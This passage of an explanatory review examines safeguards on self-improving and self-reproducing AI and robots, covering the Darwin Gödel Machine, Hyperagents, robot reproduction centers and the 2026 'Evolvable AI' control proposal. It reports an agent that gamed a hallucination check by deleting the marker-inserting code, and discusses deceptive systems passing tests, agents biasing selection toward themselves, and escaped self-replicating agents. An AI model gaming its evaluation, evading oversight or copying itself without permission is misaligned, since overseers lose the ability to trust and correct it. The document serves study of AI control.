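Experimenters who forgo uncontrolled evolution lose whatever it would add to the best controlled alternative. In mathematics and program optimization, that alternative is already very strong and may not need a population at all, so they probably lose little. Including the cost of training the LLM doesn't change this much, because an uncontrolled population would also need a capable LLM to write its mutations. This conclusion is an inference from how well the alternatives work, since nobody in these studies ran uncontrolled evolution on the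 same problems.

The inference is also about capability rather than open-endedness. People chose the 4,000 problems, just as they choose what AlphaEvolve works on. Gideoni and colleagues call present systems "a confined form of open-endedness" because people fix the parts of the setup that matter most. Lange and colleagues would like future systems to generate their own objectives. A controller could still do all the copying in such a system, but the experimenter would no longer write the selection rule. The search for transaction-scheduling programs had turned up an easy way to score well even when the programs could not change the rule.

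## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: freezing how agents improve

Freezing the reproduction code may limit improvement more in coding agents than in AlphaEvolve's programs. An agent that gets better at editing software may also get better at editing its own, so freezing the code that writes the edits could slow all later improvement. Researchers have run the same systems with that code frozen and with it free to change, and their results are the most direct evidence of how much this safeguard limits improvement.

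### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. In practice, nobody can prove this about a realistic AI system. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. It changes an agent's code, tries the new agent on programming tasks, and stores that agent with its score.

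A run starts with one agent, which is a folder of Python code around a language model. The model itself never changes. The code gives the model a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The system then repeats these steps:

1. A controller picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
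3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The controller tests the child on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on about 50 more.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, the controller adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the controller discards it.

The same agent solves the programming tasks and writes the changes, so in DGM a better programmer should also be a better meta agent.

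The controller gives each archived agent a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks starts out about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of them, but it loses that advantage once it has about ten working children. Every agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

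The agents cannot edit the parent-selection rule, the archive or the tests. Zhang and colleagues froze the rule to save money, not for safety. They expected that evolving it too could take exponentially more computing to reach the same results.

As other precautions, the researchers ran the agents in isolated sandboxes with limited network access and a strict time limit on each execution. The archive recorded every change and score, so they could trace an agent's ancestry and undo changes. They did not use the evolved agents in real software projects. A run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and produced fewer than six new agents a day, so it would have been practical for a person to read every change.

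### What a frozen editor cost

The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed and reported their Polyglot scores on a 50-task subset.

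| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the editor frozen, the system still made about 60% of the full version's gain on both benchmarks. The last two rows show the effect of changing the rule for choosing parents. Always picking the best agent reduced the gain about as much as freezing the editor did, and dropping the archive reduced it much more. People wrote all the rules, so the differences in results reflect how good each rule was, not how much control the experimenters kept.

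The comparison didn't control for budget. Both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the full one cost about $22,000 per SWE-bench run and the frozen one about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues also report repeat runs only for the full version, which averaged 40.7% over three runs on the Polyglot subset, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Models have also improved since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model that the agents used, and benchmarks like SWE-bench are too easy for the best models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues point out that stronger models can do well on such benchmarks with simpler code around them. The evolving code would then matter less, and so would freezing the part that edits it.

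### Why the frozen editor fell behind

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that improvements compound, because better agents make better changes to themselves. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) checked this against DGM's public logs and found little support for it.

If the agents were learning from their mistakes, a change prompted by one failure should repair that failure more often than it repairs others. In 145 changes that He could check, the child solved the task that prompted the change 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. Out of 58 tasks, a typical change in the full SWE-bench run repaired about seven and broke about six. Changes by better agents did not raise scores more than changes by weaker ones.

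The clearest difference was in how often an attempt produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts did when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. On Polyglot the rates were 75% and 23%. The starting agent's success rate on SWE-bench also fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the agents it was editing changed. One possible reason is that it could only overwrite whole files, which gets harder as the files grow, while the evolving agents had given themselves better editing tools.

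He also simulated the SWE-bench runs on the assumption that changes help and hurt equally on average, so that any progress comes from selection. The median best score was 51% for the full version, 44% with a frozen editor and 24% without an archive. The real runs had reached 50%, 39% and 23%. He took the simulation's settings from those same runs, so the match shows only that selection could explain the results. Still, it suggests that selection, which the experimenters controlled throughout, may have produced most of the improvement. The simulated scores also varied widely, from 37% to 65% for the full version and from 31% to 59% for the frozen one, so part of the real 11-point gap between them could be luck.

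If a frozen editor's main problem is that it produces fewer working agents, an experimenter could compensate by running more attempts. The full version produced about 39 working agents in 80 attempts, and the frozen version produced about 26. At its later success rate of 23%, the frozen version would need about 56 more attempts to catch up, bringing its cost to about $17,000, which is less than the full version's $22,000. This estimate is rough because the success rate might have kept falling and better agents cost more to test.

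### Hyperagents: a meta agent that can change

Even the full DGM has a frozen part that helps write successors. The o1 model proposes each improvement, following instructions that people wrote for coding agents. DGM also relies on its tasks requiring the same skill as self-editing. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily be better at changing its own code.

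*Hyperagents* removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can edit both. It starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It has access to all earlier agents, their scores, and the number of iterations left.

The researchers tested it on two tasks in the same run. In paper review, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that a learning program uses to judge how well a simulated robot is doing. The agents practiced by writing reward functions to make a four-legged robot walk. In the final test, they had to write one to make the robot get its body as high off the ground as possible.

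They ran each version five times for 100 iterations. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent editable | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen at the start | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
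| DGM with its coding instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions tailored to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Freezing the meta agent at the start hurt performance significantly on both tasks, but the paper-review scores exaggerate the damage. The starting agent scored 0.0 only because its answers were not in the required format. One evolved agent that accepted 99% of papers scored 49%, so an agent that gave the same answer every time could get about half of them right. The improvement in judgment was therefore closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71. In most runs, the frozen meta agent apparently failed in 100 attempts to fix a formatting problem that a programmer could have fixed with a few lines of code.

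The formatting problem may have lowered the robot scores too. An agent that failed a short initial test on either task was not given the full tests for either one and scored zero on both. An agent that designed good robot rewards could therefore rank poorly in selection because it could not format a review.

Making the meta agent editable brought no gain over DGM on coding, the task for which people had designed DGM's frozen method of proposing improvements. With the editable meta agent, the median score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the Polyglot subset and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, while DGM had reached 0.380 and 0.307.

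### Human tailoring as a substitute

The last row of the table shows DGM's results after the researchers rewrote its frozen instructions to suit each task. Its median scores rose from 0.0 on both tasks to 0.590 and 0.348. By these medians, the tailored version closed about five-sixths of the gap between the frozen and the editable meta agent on each task. The editable version still scored higher on both, but neither difference was statistically significant.

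With only five runs per version, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. There is some reason to suspect one from the robot task, where the editable version almost always found that the robot should jump, while the tailored version often settled for making it stand as tall as possible.

The tailored version was also only partly frozen. Its instructions stayed the same during a run, but the agent that carried them out could still rewrite itself. The experiment therefore shows that people can replace an editable way of proposing changes, but not that a completely frozen meta agent would do as well with the same human help.

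*Hyperagents* does not state how many hours the tailoring took. The time needed probably depends on how many kinds of task a system has to handle. A company that wants one good coding agent would have to write the instructions once, but a company building a general system might have to keep writing new ones. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, also relied on human work. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

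Human direction does not always help. In some iterations of DGM's SWE-bench runs, the controller gave the agent a goal the designers had written, such as fixing cases where it submitted no change, instead of asking o1 for a proposal. Changes based on the designers' goals raised the score by 0.34 points on average, and changes based on o1's proposals raised it by 0.33.

People can also copy what an evolved meta agent has learned, because the agent stores it in readable code and notes. The hyperagents built tools to record scores across generations, and some kept notes on why a change had failed. One set of notes recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine them. Another tool warned when nearly all of an agent's answers were the same. A designer could add any of these features to a frozen meta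 agent, much as Helmuth and colleagues took a mutation method that autoconstruction had found and made it a fixed operator.

### Evolving first and freezing later

The researchers tested a more direct way to keep what a meta agent has learned. They let meta agents evolve on paper review and robot reward design, then froze them and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. An agent gave each solution one of four grades, and its score was the share that matched human experts' grades.

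From each earlier run, the researchers chose the agent whose descendants had the highest average improvement over it, after multiplying each improvement by 0.6 for every generation between the descendant and the agent. A child's improvement of 0.2 would count as 0.12, and the same improvement in a descendant four generations away would count as only 0.026. The measure therefore favored agents that led to improvements quickly, whatever their own scores.

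| Meta agent at the start | During the run | Iterations | Median test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Frozen | 50 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Evolved on the other tasks | Frozen | 50 | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
| Original | Editable | 200 | 0.610 (0.510–0.680) |
| Evolved on the other tasks | Editable | 200 | 0.640 (0.550–0.720) |

In the second and fourth rows, the researchers transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 after 50 iterations, nearly the same as the second row. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. So most of the benefit came from the evolved method of making changes.

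Freezing the meta agent at the start eliminated almost all of the improvement on this task, but freezing it after it had evolved caused no detectable loss. The frozen, evolved meta agents did as well in 50 iterations as editable ones that started from scratch did in 200. The frozen ones had already evolved for up to 100 iterations on the other tasks, but an experimenter could reuse them many times without repeating those iterations.

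This is also promising for safety. An experimenter could let a meta agent evolve in a sandbox, examine the result, and allow only the frozen version to work on anything important. People would then have a fixed program to study instead of one that keeps changing.

But the evidence covers only one new task, and formatting again makes it harder to interpret. The starting agents scored 0.0 on mathematical grading because they did not produce answers in the required form, so any meta agent that had learned to fix such problems would make a large gain. The gains were much smaller when the researchers started from a well-designed, human-made grader. With an editable, previously evolved meta agent, the system raised that grader's accuracy from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The researchers did not test whether a frozen meta agent could have done the same.

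A meta agent frozen late might eventually fall behind, as DGM's frozen editor did when the agents around it changed. Fifty iterations may be too few to show this. If it does fall behind, the experimenter could let the meta agent evolve again, then examine and freeze the new version.

Evolving first did not help agents from the tailored DGM, whose median score in the same test was still 0.0 after 50 iterations. Those agents had relied on instructions people had written for the earlier tasks, and had apparently learned little about improving agents in general.

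### When agents choose the parents

In all of these tests, people still decided how the system chose parents. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents also could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of iterations. The paper's stated reasons are safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable.

In a separate experiment, the researchers let the agents edit parent selection too. The system started by picking parents at random. After that, the newest agent in the archive picked the parents, using whatever selection code it had inherited or written. The evaluator stayed fixed. Scores are averaged over paper review and robot reward design, and are again medians of five runs.

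| How the system chose parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| By code that the agents could edit, starting from random choice | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| By the designers' rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The agents did produce sensible rules. In every run they soon came up with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound, which picks the agent with the highest value of

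s + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where s is the agent's score, n is its number of children, N is the total number of children, and c sets how much exploration counts. The second term is large for agents with few children. Later rules added more terms and became complicated and sensitive to their settings, which the researchers think is why they did not beat the designers' rule.

The experiment shows that agents can work out a reasonable selection rule from nothing. They never started from the designers' rule, so whether they could improve a good one remains untested. The program-search system EvoX did benefit from a changing selection rule, but the programs it evolved played no part in choosing the changes.

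Letting agents choose parents could also weaken experimenter control in ways that are hard to notice. One rule that *Hyperagents* presents as typical gives a bonus to recent agents, and the agent making the choice is always the most recent. The bonus is probably an ordinary way to encourage exploration, but a rule that happened to favor the agents carrying it would tend to spread, whether or not it produced better agents.

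### Better selection rules from the designers

Designers can improve parent selection without giving the agents any control over it. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) kept DGM's basic idea of agents that edit their own code but changed how the system picks parents.

They had noticed that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. On SWE-bench and Polyglot, the measures that DGM and a similar system used had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the agents' long-term success as ancestors. The new measure pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

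estimated value = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its two children pass 2 of 10 each. Agent B passes 3 of 10, but its two children pass 6 of 10 each. DGM's rule would make A about four times as likely as B to be the next parent. The clade measure favors B, giving it 50% and A 30%. That measure's correlation with long-term success was 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

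The system then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent and picks the agent with the highest. The draws vary more for agents with few test results, so those agents still get picked sometimes. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a bad one early, whereas DGM puts every working child through a whole batch of tests.

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.67% of the tasks, while the best agents from the two older systems solved 53.33% and 50%. The lead over the better of them is small and would be two tasks in a set of 60. The saving in computing is more impressive. Wang and colleagues report that their system used 2.38 times fewer processor hours, but they changed both the selection rule and the testing schedule, so the saving may not come from the rule alone.

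This rule addresses the same bias toward short-term gains that made mutation rates evolve too low in Clune and colleagues' Avida experiments. A controller with an archive can keep a weak agent and credit it when its descendants succeed. Endogenous selection would need another way to protect lineages that succeed only later.

These experiments suggest that freezing how successors are written can substantially reduce performance if the frozen meta agent is poor, as it was at the start of the Hyperagents runs. Tailoring the meta agent, or letting it evolve before freezing it, recovers much or all of the loss. Freezing how parents are chosen has not been shown to reduce performance in these systems, provided that the designers choose a good rule. In a typical run, hyperagents used about 33 million tokens to write their changes and 51 million on tests, while picking parents took only a short calculation.

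Developers have continued to freeze parent selection when using newer models. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) builds on Hyperagents, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as meta agents, and every method in its experiments uses the Hyperagents designers' rule for choosing parents.

A fixed evaluation may limit open-endedness more than a fixed selection rule does. According to *Hyperagents*, improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never changed. Taylor's argument about fixed evaluations would predict this. The researchers suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents. A controller could still pick the parents, but people would have less say in what the agents became good at.

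### The agent that removed the evidence

One DGM experiment shows how an agent can undermine an evaluation it cannot change. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and its results instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could solve this problem.

To detect false reports, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. The model tended to imitate the markers in its history, so a marker in the model's own text meant a false report. An agent earned up to two points, one for showing no false reports and one for using tools in every call to the model.

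One agent scored 1.67 by improving how it detected and removed the made-up text. Another got a perfect 2.0, after only two changes in its lineage, by deleting the code that inserted the markers. The detector then found nothing, even if the model still invented results. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking functions from them. This kind of cheating was more common when they left those functions visible.

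The agents had no access to the checking functions or the parent-selection rule, but they could edit the code that contained the markers. Freezing the evaluation has to include everything it uses to take measurements. The sandbox could not prevent this kind of failure, because nothing left it, but the logged lineage let the researchers see exactly which change had produced the perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues warn that agents improved only for benchmark scores could develop security weaknesses or unwanted behavior, and that repeated changes could amplify these problems and make the code hard for people to understand. They report no sign of harmful or malicious behavior in their runs and are confident the work was never unsafe, but they think scaled-up versions could be. They also suggest that a system like DGM could search for safer or more interpretable agents if the evaluation rewarded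 those qualities.

*Hyperagents* also warns that self-improving systems might change much faster than people can inspect them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes could become strained or even infeasible as the systems become more capable. It adds that agents will learn any biases in the data used to score them. The paper-review agents, for example, learned to match past acceptance decisions, whether or not those decisions were fair.

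The sandboxes in these experiments seem to have had little effect on capability, because the tasks, tests and robot simulator were all inside them. Both systems also froze the language model. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the code around a model are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself, so freezing the model makes bad changes easier to undo. But the agents can never become more capable than the frozen model allows, and Zhang and colleagues would like future agents to rewrite the code that trains the model.

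Both teams see the remaining frozen parts as limits to relax eventually. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that fixing parent selection and evaluation makes experiments safer and more stable, but proposes letting agents edit both in future work. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of a self-improving system and halt it.

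## Central reproduction: robot factories and the 2026 proposal for AI

Zhang and colleagues' idea of a fixed part that can halt a self-improving system has a physical counterpart in robotics. Robots can't yet build their own offspring, so whoever owns the machinery that builds them can refuse to make a new one. Roboticists suggested relying on this years before three scientists proposed, in 2026, that AI reproduction should also stay under central human control.

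### A reproduction center with a kill switch

Researchers in evolutionary robotics evolve a robot's body, its control software, or both. Each robot has a digital genome that describes how to build it. Making a new genome is as easy as in any other evolutionary program, but turning it into a working robot takes printers, parts and assembly. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers et al., 2021) proposes allowing robots to be built only in a reproduction center. Its operators could count the robots, limit daily production, and test each new robot before releasing it. They could also halt evolution with a "kill switch" that shuts down production.

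The proposal responds to three risks. "Multiplication" is uncontrolled population growth, in which robots use up space, energy or raw materials. "Maladaptation" means robots evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, such as cutting up car tires for the rubber. "Domination" means robots become so much more capable or dependable than people that they end up arranging people's lives, as parents do for children. Eiben and colleagues stress that evolving robots could do significant harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals, especially in large cooperating groups.

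A reproduction center would deal with multiplication directly. Its protection against maladaptation would be only as good as its tests, and evolution can defeat a test, as Ofria's Avida organisms showed. It would do little about domination, because robots could gain influence gradually after passing every inspection. The kill switch stops only the production of new robots. In a related design called EvoSphere, existing robots keep operating after someone uses the switch, so the operators would need a separate way to remove them.

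Eiben and colleagues warn that robots whose form and behavior keep changing could adapt to escape the controls, so people would have to keep adjusting them. They consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the center, and more realistic that robots would stop sharing data about their operation. They suggest fitting each robot with a mandatory recorder like those in airplanes. Robots could withhold data even if the center made every copy. If the center chose parents by the performance they reported, robots that hid their failures would have more offspring.

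They also consider predicting where evolution is heading, but they say present methods can't do this for robots in the real world. Another option they consider is to build in suitable values, such as no wish to reproduce independently. But evolution can change values too, so the center would have to check that each newborn still had them.

### Rationing an ingredient on the Moon

A central factory becomes expensive when a machine's purpose is to multiply. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben discuss a planned machine that would copy itself using lunar materials. If each machine built two more in every generation, one machine would become about 2 million after 13 generations. A factory with a constant output would have to make roughly 150,000 machines per generation to reach the same total in that time.

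Ellery and Eiben therefore look for safeguards that would let the machines keep copying themselves. One is to ration salt. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth would supply them and could stop doing so. Without salt, the machines could not make some of their magnets, transparent glass or silicone plastics. A depot at the lunar south pole would also ration tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which come from asteroid material. Without these, the machines could not make motors or tool steel.

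These rations are a form of capped resource pool, which on its own would strengthen endogenous selection. Ellery and Eiben therefore add error-correcting code, which repairs mistakes in the copied instructions so that the machines don't vary and can't evolve. Their plan gives up evolution to keep exponential growth, the opposite of the tradeoff a reproduction center makes.

Ellery and Eiben warn that supply hubs would become traffic bottlenecks as the number of machines grew, and that rationing salt would not work on Mars. The machines would also recycle salt, so cutting off the supply might stop their numbers from growing without immediately stopping replacement.

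### How much the factory slows evolution

Building robots is slow with or without central control. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021) describes an early project with swimming robots in which building each generation by hand took days to weeks. *RoboBuilder* (2026) gives more detailed figures for 135 hand-assembled robots. Building and repairing them, resetting the test courses and filming took about 240 hours, or 1.8 hours per robot. Nineteen of the robots had 3D-printed parts, which took about 106 hours to print, or 5.6 hours per robot.

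At that printing speed, an evolutionary run with 50 generations of 100 robots would need about 28,000 printer hours. One printer would take more than three years, and ten would take almost four months. Much simpler bodies would be quicker to make. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes laser-cut paper structures that take less than 10 seconds each, so the 5,000 needed for a run of the same size would take less than 14 hours.

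These delays come from building the robots and would occur even if 20 independent workshops did the building. Central control adds a delay only if the center has less capacity than the workshops would, or if parts and robots have to travel further.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a British and Dutch collaboration, developed a system that builds robots without manual work. It prints a plastic skeleton, and a robot arm then inserts a unit containing the processor and battery, clips on prefabricated wheels, sensors or joints, and connects the cables. The new robot receives its control software wirelessly. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system could not build many of the bodies that evolved in simulation. Some were impossible to print or assemble, and others would have overloaded the power supply.

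The researchers tried filtering out such bodies or repairing their designs. Both methods reduced the variety of the population and made it harder for evolution to move from one workable design to another. These effects, along with a poor match between the available parts and useful bodies, greatly reduced evolution's ability to produce effective adaptations. The aim of building robots without human help had also restricted the choice of hardware. So the factory reduced capability because its machinery could build only certain bodies, not because it was the only place allowed to build robots.

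Fixed machinery could also limit open-endedness. *Evolution of Things* (2011) describes the hope that methods of assembly will eventually evolve along with the objects they produce. A center that always used the same printers and arms would rule this out, much as fixed reproduction code does in software. The center could avoid this problem by testing new construction methods on site.

The safety test for newborn robots probably adds little time, because they need a trial period anyway. Eiben points out that when evolution mixes bodies and controllers at random, a robot may inherit a controller that doesn't suit its body. He would give each robot an "infancy" in which to learn, then examine it, and remove those that fail before they can reproduce. A safety inspection could take place at the same time as the examination.

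### Robots that exchange genomes directly

Around 2000, Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack built a system with no central bottleneck, which they called embodied evolution. Eight small robots moved around a shared pen and tried to reach a light. Each had a "virtual energy" level that rose when it reached the light. Robots with more energy broadcast pieces of their control genome more often, and robots with less energy were more likely to accept the pieces they received. The evolved controllers outperformed one the researchers had designed by hand.

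Nobody copied genomes centrally in this system, and adding robots did not add work for a central coordinator. But the experimenters kept explicit selection, because the energy rule was a score they had written. The method needs no factory only because it makes no new bodies. *EMERGE Modular Robot* notes that researchers can easily transfer a new controller to an existing robot, but someone has to manufacture a new body.

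Embodied evolution is a fairer comparison for copying software than for building robots. With eight robots in a laboratory, a central computer could easily have relayed every genome by radio. This would be harder with robots on the seafloor, in caves or on another planet, where contact is slow or unreliable. Eiben expects evolution without direct human oversight to be most useful in such places.

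A reproduction center can also leave the choice of parents to the robots. In the Robot Baby Project, another system that Eiben describes, robots shared a space where they could "meet and mate", and their offspring then joined them. The simulated world Geb suggests that centralized copying of this kind may reduce open-endedness very little. But the people running the center would have less control over selection than if they chose the parents themselves.

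### The proposal for AI

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made the 2026 proposal in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. They recommend above all that the reproduction of AI systems remain under central human control. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, said in an announcement titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that this control must be "absolute and complete".

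The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists more specific measures. A person would have to give approval before an AI system could deploy itself or set itself up on a server. Reviewers would check the origin and content of adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behavior, and of merges, which combine several models into one. The proposal also includes licensing, staged releases, audits and routine tests for deception. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, adds that the proposal would keep evolving systems in a fully isolated sandbox and release the results only after testing. The commentary questions whether this would be enough, since a deceptive system might behave well until its release.

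The 2026 proposal argues for absolute control of AI reproduction because partial control would favor the systems best at getting around it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. According to the proposal, this problem is worse with AI than with animal breeding because AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system deceive people. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which did not help the animals escape.

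This is a good reason to worry about systems that are already copying themselves, but imperfect control can still be useful. Suppose that an escaped agent makes five copies of itself, as does each surviving copy, and that defenders destroy 90% of the copies. Each agent then leaves half a surviving copy on average, so the line soon dies out, typically after making about ten copies in total. If one copy in 1,000 were much better at hiding, it would take about 100 escapes to produce such a copy. But if 30% of that agent's copies survived, each agent in its line would leave 1.5 survivors on average, and the line could keep growing.

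Imperfect control can therefore work for a long time if escapes are rare. There would be less room for error with capable AI agents, because they could look for better ways to hide instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

### Boudry's objections and the authors' reply

Maarten Boudry, one of the two philosophers who compared AI development with domestication, thinks the 2026 proposal overstates how close the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he disputes its claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving toward an ecosystem scenario. He is right that people still do the selecting, because they chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring.

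The disagreement about downloadable models is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues objected that the domestication argument depends on central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. Users might select for engagement or for getting past filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still domestication. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without a central program, and their different preferences made it less likely that all varieties would develop the same bad trait.

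Boudry's answer shows that humans can keep control of selection without centralized copying, but not that any particular person or institution controls the result. A developer who releases a docile model can't stop a stranger from breeding it for fraud. Boudry accepts that such breeding could cause harm but attributes the harm to human intentions, which does little to help someone decide whether to publish a model.

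In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a fault appears once in 10 million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If the system is used 100 million times a day, the fault would appear about ten times daily.

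In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and "not without risk", but replies that breeders selected animals for thousands of years without understanding their genetics. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because an AI can be copied much faster than animals can breed. A reproduction center would not make the fault easier to find, but once it was found, the center's operators could stop making copies and would know where the existing ones were.

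Müller and colleagues also say that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. Boudry doubts that intelligence alone makes a system want to escape, and points out that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, so they are weak evidence about agents that write software and work online.

Another dispute concerns how much evidence the proposal needs. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that, when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst of them. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, citing deaths from air pollution where opposition to nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. The version of the principle that Müller and colleagues quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures",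 so the cost of absolute control still matters. Neither the abstract of *Evolvable AI*, which The Living Library reprints, nor the reply to Boudry estimates that cost.

The two sides agree on one policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Boudry thinks such a release will probably happen at some point, by accident or on purpose. This ban is much narrower than central control over all AI reproduction, because people could still copy and modify models themselves.

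### Thresholds and lineage records

The word "reproduction" needs a definition before anyone can enforce a rule about it. Rana and Singh propose assessing five properties of a system:

- whether it can create copies or new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market performance or survival select among the variants
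- whether it can reach outside resources, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots

The 2026 proposal would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. Release would also depend on conditions such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the issuer could revoke, and developers would have to test in advance that they could shut the system down.

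Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules rather than measured thresholds. The five properties also need weighting, because an ordinary coding assistant could have some form of four of them if it saved memories, wrote its own tools, went through benchmark tests and used a command line. Whether it can start lasting copies without permission probably matters most.

Lineage records have already helped researchers trace the Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score and control copying rates in Avida. Software can record a variant's parents and changes automatically, so keeping these records would add little cost for a developer that already stores its models. Most of the cost comes from reading them. At one hour per variant, a company that produced 1,000 variants a day would need 125 full-time reviewers.

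### What "absolute" would require

Absolute control would be cheapest for a company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers. Customers can use the model, and sometimes order a fine-tune (a version with extra training), without holding a copy. Because the company already controls all copying, it would mainly have to add records, reviews and better security.

Even this company could not have a person approve every copy. Cloud services start and stop identical copies of a model as demand changes, and agents often launch temporary helpers. At one minute per approval, 10,000 helpers a day would require about 21 full-time staff. Ellery and Eiben's distinction between identical and altered copies suggests a rule that would need fewer staff. Software could approve identical copies automatically, up to a fixed number and with a time limit, while people reviewed altered versions meant to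 last. The rule would also have to cover saved memories and prompts, since an agent can pass on changes in behavior through them even if the model stays the same.

Fine-tunes and merges are harder to control once people have the weights. An adapter can be less than 1% of the size of the model it modifies, so it is easy to send to someone else. The simplest kind of merge just averages the corresponding numbers in two related models:

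merged weight = a × first weight + (1 − a) × second weight

where a is a number between 0 and 1. This takes no training. A thousand fine-tunes of the same model allow 499,500 different pairs, even if everyone uses the same value of a. Nobody could review all the possible merges in advance, so a realistic rule would apply when someone wanted to publish one or use it in an important system. It would miss merges that people made and used privately.

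Signatures do not solve this problem, because people who control their own computers can replace software that refuses to run unsigned models. To make control absolute, governments would have to stop the release of weights or require the computers themselves to block unapproved models. The second option would cost computer owners money and reduce their privacy, and it would work only if nearly all suitable hardware had the restriction.

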